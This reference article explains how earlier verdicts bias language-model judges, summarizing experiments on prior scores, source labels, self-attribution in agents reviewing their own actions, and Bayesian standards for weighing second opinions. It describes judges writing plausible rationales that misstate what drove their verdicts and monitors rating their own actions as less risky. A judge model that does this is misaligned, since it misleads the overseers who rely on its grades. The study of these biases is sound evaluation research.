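# Rationalization bias in language-model judges: how an earlier verdict shapes a later one

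## What a judge model is and how it comes to see an earlier verdict

Rationalization bias in language-model judges is the tendency of a model, when grading work that already has a grade, to confirm that grade and justify it beyond what the evidence supports. Companies and researchers use language models to grade the output of other language models because there is too much for people to read. The grading model's input often includes an earlier grade, which may come from a person, a cheaper model, or the grading model itself.

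A judge model is any language model asked to score, compare or approve work. It is usually a general-purpose model given a prompt that contains the work, the grading instructions and the required reply format. Its decision is the verdict, and the written reasons for it are the rationale. An earlier verdict is a previous decision on the same item that the judge can see while judging, whether it came from that judge or another source.

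### Kinds of judging task

In rubric scoring, the judge grades one answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria with guidance on what earns each score. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical version. The judge receives a task, an answer and a rubric, and must return a score from 0 to 5, a yes or no on acceptance, a rationale and any flags. Scores from 3 up to 4 count as good and scores from 4 up to 5 as very good, but acceptance requires at least 4.0. An answer can therefore be rated good and still be rejected, and near the threshold a shift of a few tenths of a point can change whether it is accepted.

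A judge can also compare two answers and name the better one, or call a tie. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, study this with summaries. For each source document, their judge sees one summary by a language model and one by an older extractive program, which copies sentences from the source. The judge returns a ranking and a free-text explanation. They randomize the order of the two summaries in each trial because judge models are known to favour an answer for its position. A judge that compares answers doesn't have to decide what a score of 3.5 means, but its verdict is only relative, so the better summary may still be poor.

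Judging an agent is harder. An agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps, editing files or querying databases, and the judge has to decide whether it did the job. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) give their judges the agent's full trajectory, which is the record of every step, and tools for inspecting whatever the agent left behind. In one case, a database migration, the judge can open the new database, confirm that all 200 rows arrived, and pass the run. The hope is that a judge that can check the work itself will rely less on what others have told it.

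Verdicts take other forms too. A judge in a compliance system may assign each message a category, and one in a safety monitor may give a risk rating from 0 to 10 to an action that an agent is about to take.

Most of these judges also write a rationale. A language model generates each word based on the words before it, so a written rationale can affect the score only if it comes first. Kapetanovic and colleagues list the score before the rationale in their reply format. If a judge fills in the fields in that order without reasoning beforehand, its explanation may still be accurate, but it cannot have helped produce the score.

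### How an earlier verdict gets into the prompt

A language model does not by itself carry anything over from one call to the next. Apart from what it learned in training, it has only the text in its context window, which is the prompt and the conversation so far. A judge therefore sees an earlier verdict only if a person or a piece of software puts it in the context window, which commonly happens in four ways.

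One way a judge can see an earlier verdict is in a revision loop. A model writes a draft and a judge scores it. If the score is too low, the model revises the draft and the judge scores it again. Developers tend to keep some record of this process with the draft. In the prompts that Kapetanovic and colleagues wrote, the record is a short block with the attempt number, a note that the text is a revision, and the prior score. The block includes no instruction to use that score.

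A judge may also see an earlier verdict because of screening. Running a strong model on everything costs a lot, so a cheap model labels each item first and a stronger judge reviews it. Kapetanovic and colleagues drew on a real compliance check on messaging campaigns, where a small classifier had sorted messages as compliant, drifting or prohibited. Of 441 messages that people had also labelled, the classifier got 219 right. With that many errors, a second judgment is worth having, but it could repeat them if it follows the first. People also supply material that the judge sees. Brown and colleagues mention notes from human reviewers, and rubrics that anticipate a particular failure. Such a rubric hints at a verdict without stating one.

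The earlier verdict is harder to spot when a model reviews its own work, because no score appears in the conversation. Chat models see a conversation as a series of turns, some belonging to the user and some to the model itself. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that write a change to a program and then review their own pull request, the formal proposal to merge that change into the project. It also describes assistants that decide whether an action they have just proposed is safe. In both cases the work is in the model's own turn, and putting it forward amounts to a favourable opinion of it. Khullar and colleagues use the term self-attribution bias for the tendency to rate the same action as more correct or less risky when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

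The last case is an appeal, in which a user or another program asks the judge to justify, reconsider or change its verdict. The judge then sees its own verdict and rationale together with an objection. It can fail by defending a bad verdict or by abandoning a good one under pressure. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) reports that earlier research concentrated on initial judgments and left open whether a decision remains stable after the judge has made it.

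The routes differ in how much information they give the judge. A bare score of 3 gives it nothing to check, whereas a reviewer's note that the date in the second paragraph is wrong contains a claim the judge can test against the text. A judge that changes its verdict after testing that claim is working as it should. The routes also differ in whose verdict the judge sees, and it might treat its own differently from someone else's. Real systems mix these routes, as when one model drafts, scores and redrafts within a single long conversation.

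### One summary through a revision loop

In an invented example, a model summarizes a news article about a drug trial but leaves out that the trial ended early. The judge gives the summary a 3 on the 0 to 5 scale, rejects it, and explains that it reads well but omits an important fact. The verdict is fair, and the writing model adds a sentence saying that the trial ended early.

The second call to the judge contains the article, the new summary, the rubric, the attempt number (2) and the prior score (3). Suppose that a judge would give the new summary 4.1 without seeing those two numbers, but this one gives it 3.8. The reply format requires a rationale, so the judge has to find a fault, perhaps that the new sentence is a little long. The summary goes back to the writing model, which shortens a sentence that was fine, and the third call includes a prior score of 3.8.

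The 3 was given to an earlier draft. It may still carry some information, for instance that this writing model finds the task hard, but it cannot show whether the revised draft includes the missing fact. Drafts that reach 4.0 leave the loop, so a judge inside it sees only prior scores below that threshold, and any drift toward the prior score is a drift toward rejection. Kapetanovic and colleagues drew their prior scores from below 4.0 for this reason. A screening label can push a judge toward either acceptance or rejection.

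The log contains two scores, each with a plausible reason, but a reader can't tell from it whether the 3.8 came from the summary or from the earlier 3. To find out, someone has to run the judge on the same summary with the 3 removed.

### The human findings behind the names

Most of the vocabulary for these effects comes from experiments on people, some of which have held up better than others.

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring, in which seeing a number shifts a person's later estimate toward it. They spun a wheel of fortune, asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who had seen a 10 and 45 among people who had seen a 65, and paying people for accuracy did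 not reduce the effect. A prior score in a judge model's prompt resembles the number on the wheel, except that the score usually carries some information about what is being judged.

Choice-supportive bias began as a finding about memory. Mather, Shafir and Johnson (2000), in *Misremembrance of Options Past*, had students choose between two job candidates and asked them a few minutes later which candidate had which features. The students' answers favoured the candidate they had picked, even for features that neither candidate had. The bias seems to depend on believing that one made the choice. *Remembering chosen and assigned options* reports no such bias for options that people had merely received. In *Memory attributions for choices*, Henkel and Mather misled some people about which option they had picked and found that memory favoured the one they believed they had picked. Applied to judge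 models, the term means greater confidence in an option because the model can see that it chose that option before. Memory plays little part here, since the earlier choice is in the model's context.

Research on commitment bias, or escalation of commitment, goes back to an experiment that Barry Staw published in 1976. Participants put 10 million dollars of a company's money into one of two divisions, or learned that another manager had done so. They then saw five years of results and split a further 20 million between the divisions (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*). Among participants who had made the first choice themselves, those who saw bad results put 64.8 percent of the new money into the same division, compared with 46.0 percent for those who saw good results. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993),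 who cite these figures in *Escalation Bias*, found little sign of the effect in seven comparisons of their own on marketing decisions. The replication by Dhanda and colleagues, with 400 people, partly supported Staw's findings. People put more money into a choice they had made than into one they had inherited, but those who had made the choice gave it about 11.5 million dollars after good results and 8.4 million after bad ones, the opposite of Staw's pattern.

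In *Confirmation Bias*, Nickerson (1998) uses the term for seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour what one already believes or expects. *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)* retells the classic demonstration, in which Peter Wason in 1960 told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. The rule was any increasing sequence, but most students proposed only triples that fitted their own first guess, such as even numbers going up by two, and 23 got the rule wrong at the first attempt. *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* cites a finding that people become less sensitive to new information once they have made a choice, which is closer to the situation of a judge that has already given a verdict.

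None of this shows that a language model will behave the same way. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models 30 short scenarios covering six human biases, and only anchoring went in the same direction as in people. Four of the other five, including confirmation and escalation of commitment, leaned the opposite way in every model. With five scenarios per bias, that reversal was statistically reliable only for framing, the effect of describing the same options as gains or as losses. The models did not grade work that already had a verdict, so the results don't show how judges behave. They are still a good reason to treat the name of a human bias, when applied to a judge, as a description of its behaviour and to look for the cause separately.

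### Two meanings of rationalization bias

The term "rationalization bias" covers two different faults. The first is in the decision itself. The judge confirms an earlier verdict, or follows a hint about what the verdict should be, and then justifies the result. Brown and colleagues study this as confirmation bias. Their judges can gather the right evidence and still interpret it to fit the verdict that a note in the prompt suggested.

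The other is a fault in the explanation. Tapwal and colleagues use the term "rationalization bias" itself to mean the systematic production of plausible-sounding rationales that cite features which did not cause the decision. They are concerned with rationales that fit a hint, such as a label naming the source of a summary, when they should fit the text.

The two faults can occur separately. A judge might prefer summary A to summary B whether or not it sees labels. Without labels, it praises A for covering the source well. When told that a language model wrote A, it praises the fluent style. The label has changed its stated reasons but not its verdict. Another judge might fail sound work and write that it is deferring to an expert who had already judged the work inadequate. That verdict is wrong, but the rationale accurately explains how the judge reached it. Someone who audited only the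 rationales would notice the deference but take the praise for style at face value.

This reference covers both faults and names them separately. "Rationalization bias in the verdict" means that the judge sides with an earlier verdict or a hint more than the evidence supports. "Rationalization bias in the reasons" means that the judge writes an explanation that fits the hint instead of the text, whether or not the verdict changes.

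## When agreeing with an earlier verdict is a mistake

A judge model may be right to agree with an earlier verdict, since the verdict may be correct and a second opinion is often a good reason to reconsider. Agreement is a bias only when the judge moves toward the earlier verdict by more than that verdict justifies as evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new information, can be used to calculate how large a shift is justified.

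### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose a judge compares answers A and B and assigns a 70 percent probability to A being better. It then receives the verdict of another judge, which picks the better answer 80 percent of the time and chose B. Suppose also that the judges' mistakes are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the probability of a mistake by the other.

If A really is better, the other judge says B only by mistake, with probability 0.2. If B is better, it says B with probability 0.8. Bayes' rule combines these figures with the first judge's starting belief:

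P(A | other judge says B) = (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.14 / 0.38 ≈ 0.37

The first judge should now think that B is probably better. Had the other judge said A, belief in A should have risen:

P(A | other judge says A) = (0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.56 / 0.62 ≈ 0.90

So a judge whose confidence rises from 70 to 90 percent because someone agreed with it may be reasoning correctly. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used this calculation as their ideal in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked models two-choice questions about the latitude of cities, then showed them the answer of an adviser with a stated accuracy. The models' confidence departed from the ideal in both directions.

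Before the first judge hears the other's opinion, it should give a 62 percent chance to hearing A and a 38 percent chance to hearing B. Averaging the two resulting beliefs in those proportions gives exactly 70 percent. This holds for any Bayesian reasoner, which can expect to change its mind but cannot expect to change it in a particular direction:

E[belief after − belief before | belief before] = 0

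*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) turns this property into a test that needs no answer key. The test measures how well a model's starting belief predicts the change in its belief after reasoning. A positive slope between the two means high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall further. The paper reports positive slopes across forecasting questions, contested opinions from Reddit and decisions on conference papers. A model whose first guesses were too cautious would also produce a positive slope, so a positive slope alone does not identify a fault. On the forecasting questions, however, steeper slopes went with less accurate answers.

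### The judge's own verdict, seen again

Now suppose the same judge, still 70 percent sure of A, sees only one new thing in its prompt, a line reporting that it chose A before. It reached that verdict by reading the same two answers against the same rubric. If the verdict simply follows from that material, the judge would have written "A" on reading it whichever answer is really better. The line is equally probable either way, so it cancels out of Bayes' rule:

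P(A | material, own verdict A) = P(A | material) = 0.70

A judge that instead treats its earlier verdict as new evidence from a separate source that is right 70 percent of the time will raise its confidence from 70 to 84 percent. If it counts the verdict again on a third pass, its confidence reaches 93 percent, although it has learned nothing more about either answer.

Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, observes that people explaining why they believe something list their evidence, not the fact that they believe it. A second person who has the same evidence and adds the first person's belief to the list seems to count the evidence twice, which philosophers call double counting. Kelly compares this to car insurance. Insurers consider age because teenagers on average drive more recklessly, but an insurer that knew exactly how recklessly one teenager drove would have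 no further use for the teenager's age. The driving facts "screen off" the age: P(accident | facts, age) = P(accident | facts).

A judge could also avoid double counting by relying on its earlier verdict and disregarding the work. In *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, Weatherson (2009) argues that the principle that would allow this is false. One objection is that people shouldn't ignore evidence they have. For a judge model, following the principle would also make rereading the work pointless. Weatherson also warns of "epistemic laundering", in which two people who have made the same unreasonable judgment treat their agreement as grounds for keeping it. In a judging system, the two can be separate calls to the same model.

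The same reasoning applies whether the earlier verdict came from the judge or from another model. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* holds that an opinion is no more or less rational merely because it is mine rather than my peer's. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, likewise counts people's past selves among their advisers. A judge's earlier verdict deserves little weight because it is based on material the judge already has, and another model's verdict would deserve just as little if it repeated the same reading of that material.

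One reason to expect language models to make this mistake is that they learn from text by people who often knew things they didn't write down. In training, a confident statement is therefore some evidence that its writer had grounds for it, and a model may treat its own confident statements the same way. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model that has learned to imitate the expert, but doesn't know where the prize is, picks a box at random. If it then treats its choice as the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is inside, when the correct probability is still one half.

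Their remedy is to treat the model's own choice as an intervention, written do(choice), which by itself reveals nothing about where the prize was:

P(prize location | do(choice)) = P(prize location)

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) applies the idea to language models, using the example of a model that names Maxwell as the author of a text and then treats its own statement as evidence that this is true. The error can occur only when a relevant fact is hidden from the model. If the model can see where the prize is, it learns nothing more from its choice, whether or not it treats that choice as evidence. A judge whose prompt contains everything relevant to the verdict is closer to this safe case than one that has to guess whether a claim about the outside world is true.

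### Shared mistakes

Kelly does not regard the double-counting argument as a decisive reason to dismiss a second opinion, even one from a judge that read the same two answers, as the 80-percent judge did. People can misjudge what their evidence supports, and another competent reader's conclusion is evidence of whether they have. For judge models, the value of a second reading depends on how much its mistakes differ from those of the first.

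A model rereading the same material will often repeat its mistakes, but not always. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) treats run-to-run instability as a separate problem from bias, because a fixed judge may return different verdicts on identical answers. An earlier verdict from the same model can therefore carry a little information, as a second throw of a heavily weighted die would. A formula for the effective number of independent votes shows how little:

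effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of verdicts and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Two runs with a correlation of 0.9 count as about 1.05 independent votes.

Switching to a different model is only a limited safeguard, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven model families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine verdicts equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language-model judges repeated another judge's confident errors in 218 of 252 verdicts,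 when about 121 were expected. One explanation given in the paper is that the wording of the criterion led all the judges to the same answer, in which case even a judge with no connection to the first would repeat its error.

Shared mistakes change the probabilities for answers A and B. If the two judges were independent, they would both be wrong on 6 percent of such items. Suppose they are both wrong on 12 percent, which corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.33, the average that Kohli measured on a task with two options. Agreement should then raise belief in A to 84 percent instead of 90. Disagreement should lower it to 31 percent, a slightly larger drop than before. When the judges disagree, exactly one is right, and shared mistakes remove a larger share of the cases where the less accurate judge is right.

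The ideal calculation that Kumaran and colleagues used as a benchmark treats the advice as independent. But their prompt described the adviser as another model trained on exactly the same dataset, which complicates the comparison because it gives the answering model reason to expect overlapping errors.

Ignoring all further reports from a source the judge has already heard would be a mistake too. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated exactly how much agreeing reports from one source should count in a simple case, where two sources each issue three reports and each report is right 65 percent of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source count as three separate reports if their errors are independent, as 1.70 if the correlation between their errors is 0.3, as 1.27 if it is 0.6, and as one if they are exact copies. Newsrooms deal with copies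 through their two-source rule, which counts independent sources, not publications (*Copies Are Not Confirmations*, 2026).

Shao and colleagues also told models to count each source only once. When the reports' errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction almost exactly in all 744 cases, which made their answers worse. Without the instruction, their answers had been very close to the correct probabilities. The prompts stated how reliable the reports were and how much their errors overlapped, so at least these two models could do the arithmetic when given the figures. A judge that reads a prior score in a revision loop has to guess these figures.

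### When the earlier rationale contains real work

An earlier rationale can contain evidence that a judge cannot get on its second call. Suppose a judge runs a program's tests on its first call and records that two of the thirty failed. On its second call, it is given the code and this record but cannot run anything. The test results are evidence even though the same model produced them, and the judge should move toward the earlier verdict. The verdict itself, "fail", adds almost nothing to the results. If only the verdict had survived, it would deserve some weight as a stand-in for them.

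An earlier verdict can also deserve weight because it came from a long calculation or from careful work. Kelly accepts that someone who has examined the evidence hastily should give weight to the judgment of someone who has examined it closely. A judge that skims a forty-page report has reason to give weight to a verdict from an earlier call that went through it page by page.

A language model can write that it checked the totals without having checked them, so the next judge can't confirm the check from that statement alone. If the rationale sets out the sum, the judge can redo it.

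In *ProofPatch* (2026), a judge model decided whether mathematical statements had been translated faithfully into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. The judge was 84.5 percent accurate on its own and 84.0 percent accurate when given evidence from Lean's kernel, the program that does the verifying. The evidence did not improve accuracy because the judge had already flagged most of the translations that the evidence exposed.

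The kernel evidence was still valuable where it disagreed with the judge. It refuted 47 statements or found them contradictory. The judge disagreed on seven of these, and the correct label matched the kernel's result in five. On graduate-level statements, the judge flagged 78 translations as unfaithful and was right about 40, while the kernel evidence flagged only eight and was right about seven. A judge would be mistaken to dismiss this evidence as just another earlier opinion.

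### The independence condition and cue invariance

For most real judging tasks nobody can calculate the belief that a judge ought to reach. Experimenters can still run the judge with and without the earlier verdict and compare the results. The independence condition requires the average score to be the same either way:

mean score with the earlier verdict = mean score without it

Kapetanovic and colleagues state it for three versions of a prompt. One has no history, one notes that the text is a revision, and one also gives an attempt number and a prior score. With μ for the mean score, the condition is:

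μ(no history) = μ(revision note) = μ(prior score)

The total effect of the history is μ(prior score) − μ(no history). Part of this comes from the revision note. The rest combines the effect of the prior score with any effect of the attempt number, because the two appear together.

Kapetanovic and colleagues drew the prior scores at random, so the scores carried no information about the texts. But they presented the scores as genuine, so a judge that saw a prior score of 2 had some reason to think someone had found the text poor. A shift in the mean shows that the judge's score depended on something unrelated to the text's quality, but not that the judge reasoned badly from what it had been told, so they limit their conclusions to independence.

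Earlier verdicts can also shift individual scores without changing the mean. If a text deserves 3.5, a judge might give it 3.2 after seeing an earlier score of 2 and 3.8 after seeing a 5. If the two cases are equally common, the mean is still 3.5.

Cue invariance is stricter. Tapwal and colleagues call a judge cue-invariant if its verdict and its rationale both stay the same when only the cue changes. Let X be the fixed texts, C the cue, r the verdict and e the rationale. The requirement for the verdict is:

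P(r | X, C) = P(r | X)

In words, the cue must not change how likely the judge is to give each verdict. The requirement for the rationale is:

E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X]

Here φ is any measurable property of the rationale, such as how much it praises fluency, and the cue must not change its average. Tapwal and colleagues call a failure of the first requirement outcome anchoring and a failure of the second rationale anchoring, so they use "anchoring" for the influence of any cue, not only a number. To test for both, they compare a blind condition with four others, in which they show the true source labels, swap them, attach a credible-looking but meaningless badge, or show swapped labels and then correct them. They also derive several numerical measures from these comparisons.

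They use cue invariance as a substitute for faithfulness, which means that a rationale reflects what actually determined the verdict. Their formula for faithfulness is P(r | X, e) = P(r | X), which they consider impractical to test because nobody can list every feature of the text that might matter. Even a completely honest rationale would also violate the formula if the judge's verdicts vary from run to run, because a rationale usually reveals the verdict it supports.

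The independence condition and cue invariance are suitable standards only for information that should make no difference. A true source label is a borderline case, since summaries by language models may be better on average, but a judge that can read the summary is in much the same position as the insurer that has the driving facts. A competent reviewer's independent verdict, however, is evidence, and a judge that never responded to one would be ignoring it. Passing either test also doesn't make a judge accurate, since a judge that always chose the first answer and always gave the same reason would pass both.

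### What three explanations predict

A judge might fail these tests for several reasons. The earlier number alone may shift its score, as in anchoring. The judge may respond to the reasons given with the earlier verdict, or it may favour a verdict because the verdict appears to be its own. Each explanation predicts a different result when an experimenter changes one factor and holds the rest fixed.

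| Explanation | Change the value shown | Change the quality of the reasons | Change the named author | Add new contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull toward a number | The score follows the value, so a prior 1 lowers it more than a prior 3 | No effect; a bare number is enough | No effect | The score moves with the evidence but stays closer to the number than a blind score would |
| Response to the reasons given | Little effect unless the reasons change too | Large effect; sound reasons persuade more than weak ones | Little effect once the judge can check the reasons | The judge changes its verdict if the evidence defeats the reasons |
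| Loyalty to its own verdict | The judge keeps whichever verdict it appears to have given | Little effect; the judge holds on even without reasons | Large effect; the pull fades when the verdict carries another name | The judge needs stronger evidence to change than it would if the verdict were someone else's |

Changing the earlier score that a judge sees may give an ambiguous result. The judge might lower its own score by the same amount whether it sees a 1 or a 3, because it takes either number to mean that the text failed last time. This would be evidence against the judge simply moving its score toward the number it sees, but the earlier score would still be affecting its verdict.

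Results are harder to interpret when a test changes the named author of the earlier verdict, because the name also suggests how reliable the verdict is. A judge that gives more weight to a senior specialist than to an unknown model may be right to do so. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models weigh a message differently depending on its claimed source, even when nothing in the transcript confirms the claim. A fair test of whether a judge favors its own verdicts has to keep the stated accuracy fixed and change only whether the earlier verdict appears to be the judge's own.

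When an experimenter gives the judge reasons to change a verdict, the quality of those reasons has to be separated from their persuasiveness, because a judge that accepts a fluent but false objection is responding to reasons but still making a mistake. New contrary evidence should move the judge at least somewhat under all three explanations, so the useful comparison is with a judge that receives the same evidence without seeing the earlier verdict.

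The explanations can also all be true at once. When a model rescores work it has revised, its input may include an earlier score, a set of reasons and evidence that it wrote the work, and the final score alone isn't enough to tell which of these affected it.

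## Experiments that show only an earlier score or label

An experimenter can remove two of these influences by showing the judge an earlier score with no reasons and no author, so that the judge has no argument to weigh and no indication that the score was its own. Kapetanovic and colleagues did this on a large scale and found that the earlier score usually lowers the new one. Their results do not establish whether the judge is responding to the number or to what the number implies.

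### Random earlier scores on fixed texts

The experiment used 20 tasks, five each in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. GPT-5.2, which was not one of the judges, wrote one answer per task and was instructed to make it competent but not exceptional. The researchers screened the answers by hand and regenerated any that were uniformly excellent or poor. The answers then stayed fixed, so a difference in average scores had to come from the rest of the prompt.

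Eight judges scored every answer with each of the three prompts described earlier: no history (the blind condition), a revision note, and a revision note with an attempt number and a random prior score below 4.0. Each judge scored each combination of answer and prompt 100 times at each of four temperatures, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Of the 192,000 calls, 185,271 returned a usable score. Most of the failures came from the smaller open models.

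Repeating a call 100 times measures very precisely how a judge treats one text, but not how it treats other texts. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore calculated their intervals by resampling the tasks, which shows how much each average depends on the tasks they chose. The table compares the prior-score condition with the blind condition.

| Judge | Change in mean score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
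|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.40 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to 0.038 | +4.19 |

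Seven of the eight intervals lie below zero, two of them only just. Claude 4.5 Sonnet has the largest drop and the widest interval, so its drop varied a great deal from text to text. Model size doesn't explain the differences, since among the three Llama models the smallest reacted most and the middle one least. Temperature made no consistent difference either.

The researchers used the score to determine whether the judge accepted an answer, regardless of what the judge put in its own yes-or-no field. A larger drop in scores doesn't always produce more rejections. Llama-3.2-3B lowered its scores more than three times as much as Gemma-2-9B did but rejected fewer additional answers, presumably because fewer of its scores were close to the acceptance threshold. The two increases in acceptance at the bottom of the table are too uncertain to count as effects.

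Some of the drop might be a ceiling effect. If a judge would give an answer 5 in the blind condition, that score can only go down, so any disturbance to the prompt would lower the judge's average. Kapetanovic and colleagues checked the 60 combinations of judge and task with blind averages from 3.0 up to 4.5. Scores fell in 50 of them, and the average drop across all 60 was 0.227, so the ceiling can't be the whole explanation.

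Scores for code review fell by only 0.047 on average, compared with 0.282 for creative writing, 0.322 for summarization and 0.338 for factual questions. Perhaps a judge is more certain about a bug than about the quality of a story. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models with low confidence in a numerical estimate are easier to anchor, even when the estimate is accurate. But Kapetanovic and colleagues did not measure the judges' confidence, and they used only five code-review answers, so the difference could come from those particular answers.

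### Does a lower number pull harder?

If the judges anchor in the classic sense, a prior score of 1.0 should lower the new score more than a prior score of 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 on one creative-writing answer, which they picked because it showed a strong effect. They ran the judge 100 times blind, 100 times with the revision note, and 100 times with each of the prior scores 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9. The mean score was 5.00 blind, 4.80 with the note and 4.358 with a prior score.

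Kapetanovic and colleagues also examined the probabilities the model assigned to possible scores. A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens, assigning a probability to each possible next token. For the first token of the score, GPT-4.1 in the blind condition gave the digit 5 a probability of 0.926 and the digit 4 a probability of 0.074. When a prior score was shown, the probability of the digit 4 rose to nearly 1, and changing the prior score from 1.0 to 3.9 made almost no difference. They call this a threshold-like response, meaning that the score drops when a prior score is shown but hardly varies with its value.

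However, the probe reads only the first digit, and the mean of 4.358 shows that the judge also used decimals. A prior score of 1.0 could have led to more replies of 4.2, and a prior score of 3.9 to more replies of 4.5, without changing the first digit.

In a separate test, the same judge behaved differently when it scored a summary of a text about relativity. Its new score rose by 0.267 for every extra point in the prior score. Its mean score was 4.245 in the blind condition and 3.817 with a prior score. A straight line with that slope would put its new score at about 3.4 after a prior score of 1.0 and about 4.2, almost its blind score, after a prior score of 3.9. On this text, GPT-4.1 did roughly what anchoring predicts.

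*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) uses an index from psychology that puts such a slope in context:

anchor index = |median after high anchor − median after low anchor| / |high anchor − low anchor|

An index of 0 means the anchor's value has no effect, and an index of 1 means answers move as far as the anchors do. The medians from the wheel-of-fortune experiment give an index of 20/55, or about 0.36. The slope of 0.267 on the summary is a similar measure, though based on means, so the anchors there affected GPT-4.1 somewhat less than the wheel affected people in 1974.

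The probe also covered three Llama models. Only the smallest partly repeated the pattern, with its mean score falling by 0.120 and little variation across the values shown. The other two hardly changed their scores, so their flat responses are not evidence of a threshold. The main experiment drew prior scores from the whole range below 4.0 for all eight judges and all 20 texts, which is enough data to test the pattern broadly, but the paper reports slopes only for a few selected pairings. The evidence for a threshold-like response therefore comes mostly from one judge and one text.

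### A number, or news of a failure

A threshold-like response fits the possibility raised earlier that the judge treats any score below the pass mark as a sign that the text failed last time. Even the revision note, which contains no number, lowered the mean in the creative-writing probe by 0.20, out of a total drop of 0.642.

People react to such news too. In *Prior and Prejudice*, Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) analysed reviews by 133 people, mostly graduate students, who each assessed one of 19 machine-learning papers. About half saw a line on the first page stating that a leading conference had rejected the paper. They scored it 0.78 points lower on a 10-point scale than the others (95 percent interval 0.24 to 1.30), which is close to GPT-4.1's average drop as a share of the scale. The reviewers had no earlier score to anchor on, but Stelmakh and colleagues suggest that the rejection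 itself might act as an anchor. They also consider deference to the earlier reviewers and confirmation bias, but their experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

Kapetanovic and colleagues showed judge models only failing scores. Showing them prior scores above the threshold as well would help to separate the two explanations. An anchored judge should raise its score steadily as the prior score goes from 3.5 to 4.9. If a judge responds only to pass or fail, its score should jump as the prior score goes from 3.9 to 4.1 and stay fairly flat on either side. In an experiment by Teplitskiy and colleagues, described by Stelmakh and colleagues, medical-school faculty reviewing grant applications saw invented scores from other reviewers, some above their own and some below. Forty-seven percent of the faculty changed their scores, in all but one case toward the scores they had seen.

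A second missing control is an irrelevant number in the same position. The comparison with the revision note doesn't isolate the prior score, because that score comes with an attempt number and a different layout. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore call for a matched prompt with a meaningless number, such as a file number of 2.7. If the judge's score fell just as much with that number, neither a prior judgment nor a past failure would be needed to explain the drop. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* already includes random irrelevant numbers in its tests on general estimation questions, so the control is practical.

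A prompt's layout can affect a judge's scores. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) listed a rubric's score descriptions from 5 down to 1 instead of from 1 up to 5. With the temperature set to 0, this changed 24 percent of GPT-4o's scores on one benchmark and 46 percent of those from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. It is therefore risky to assume that adding a few lines to a prompt has no effect of its own. But these figures count changes in either direction, so they don't explain why seven judges all became stricter.

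### Scores from the whole scale

Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, asked models to review 98 published health papers and score each from 1 to 4. The models first saw a note that attributed a score to a specialized model, and each paper was tested with all four possible scores in the note. In the main setting, Llama-3.1-8B gave the same score as the note in 31.89 percent of cases. A judge that ignored the note would match it 25 percent of the time, because each paper appeared equally often with each score. The correlation between the note's score and the judge's score was 0.32. The score in the note therefore influenced the judge here, but the judge usually did not copy it.

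They also prompted the judge to treat the earlier score as "the Bayesian prior" and to depart from it only on substantial evidence, so a judge that followed the score was partly following instructions. Kapetanovic and colleagues did not instruct their judges to use the earlier score.

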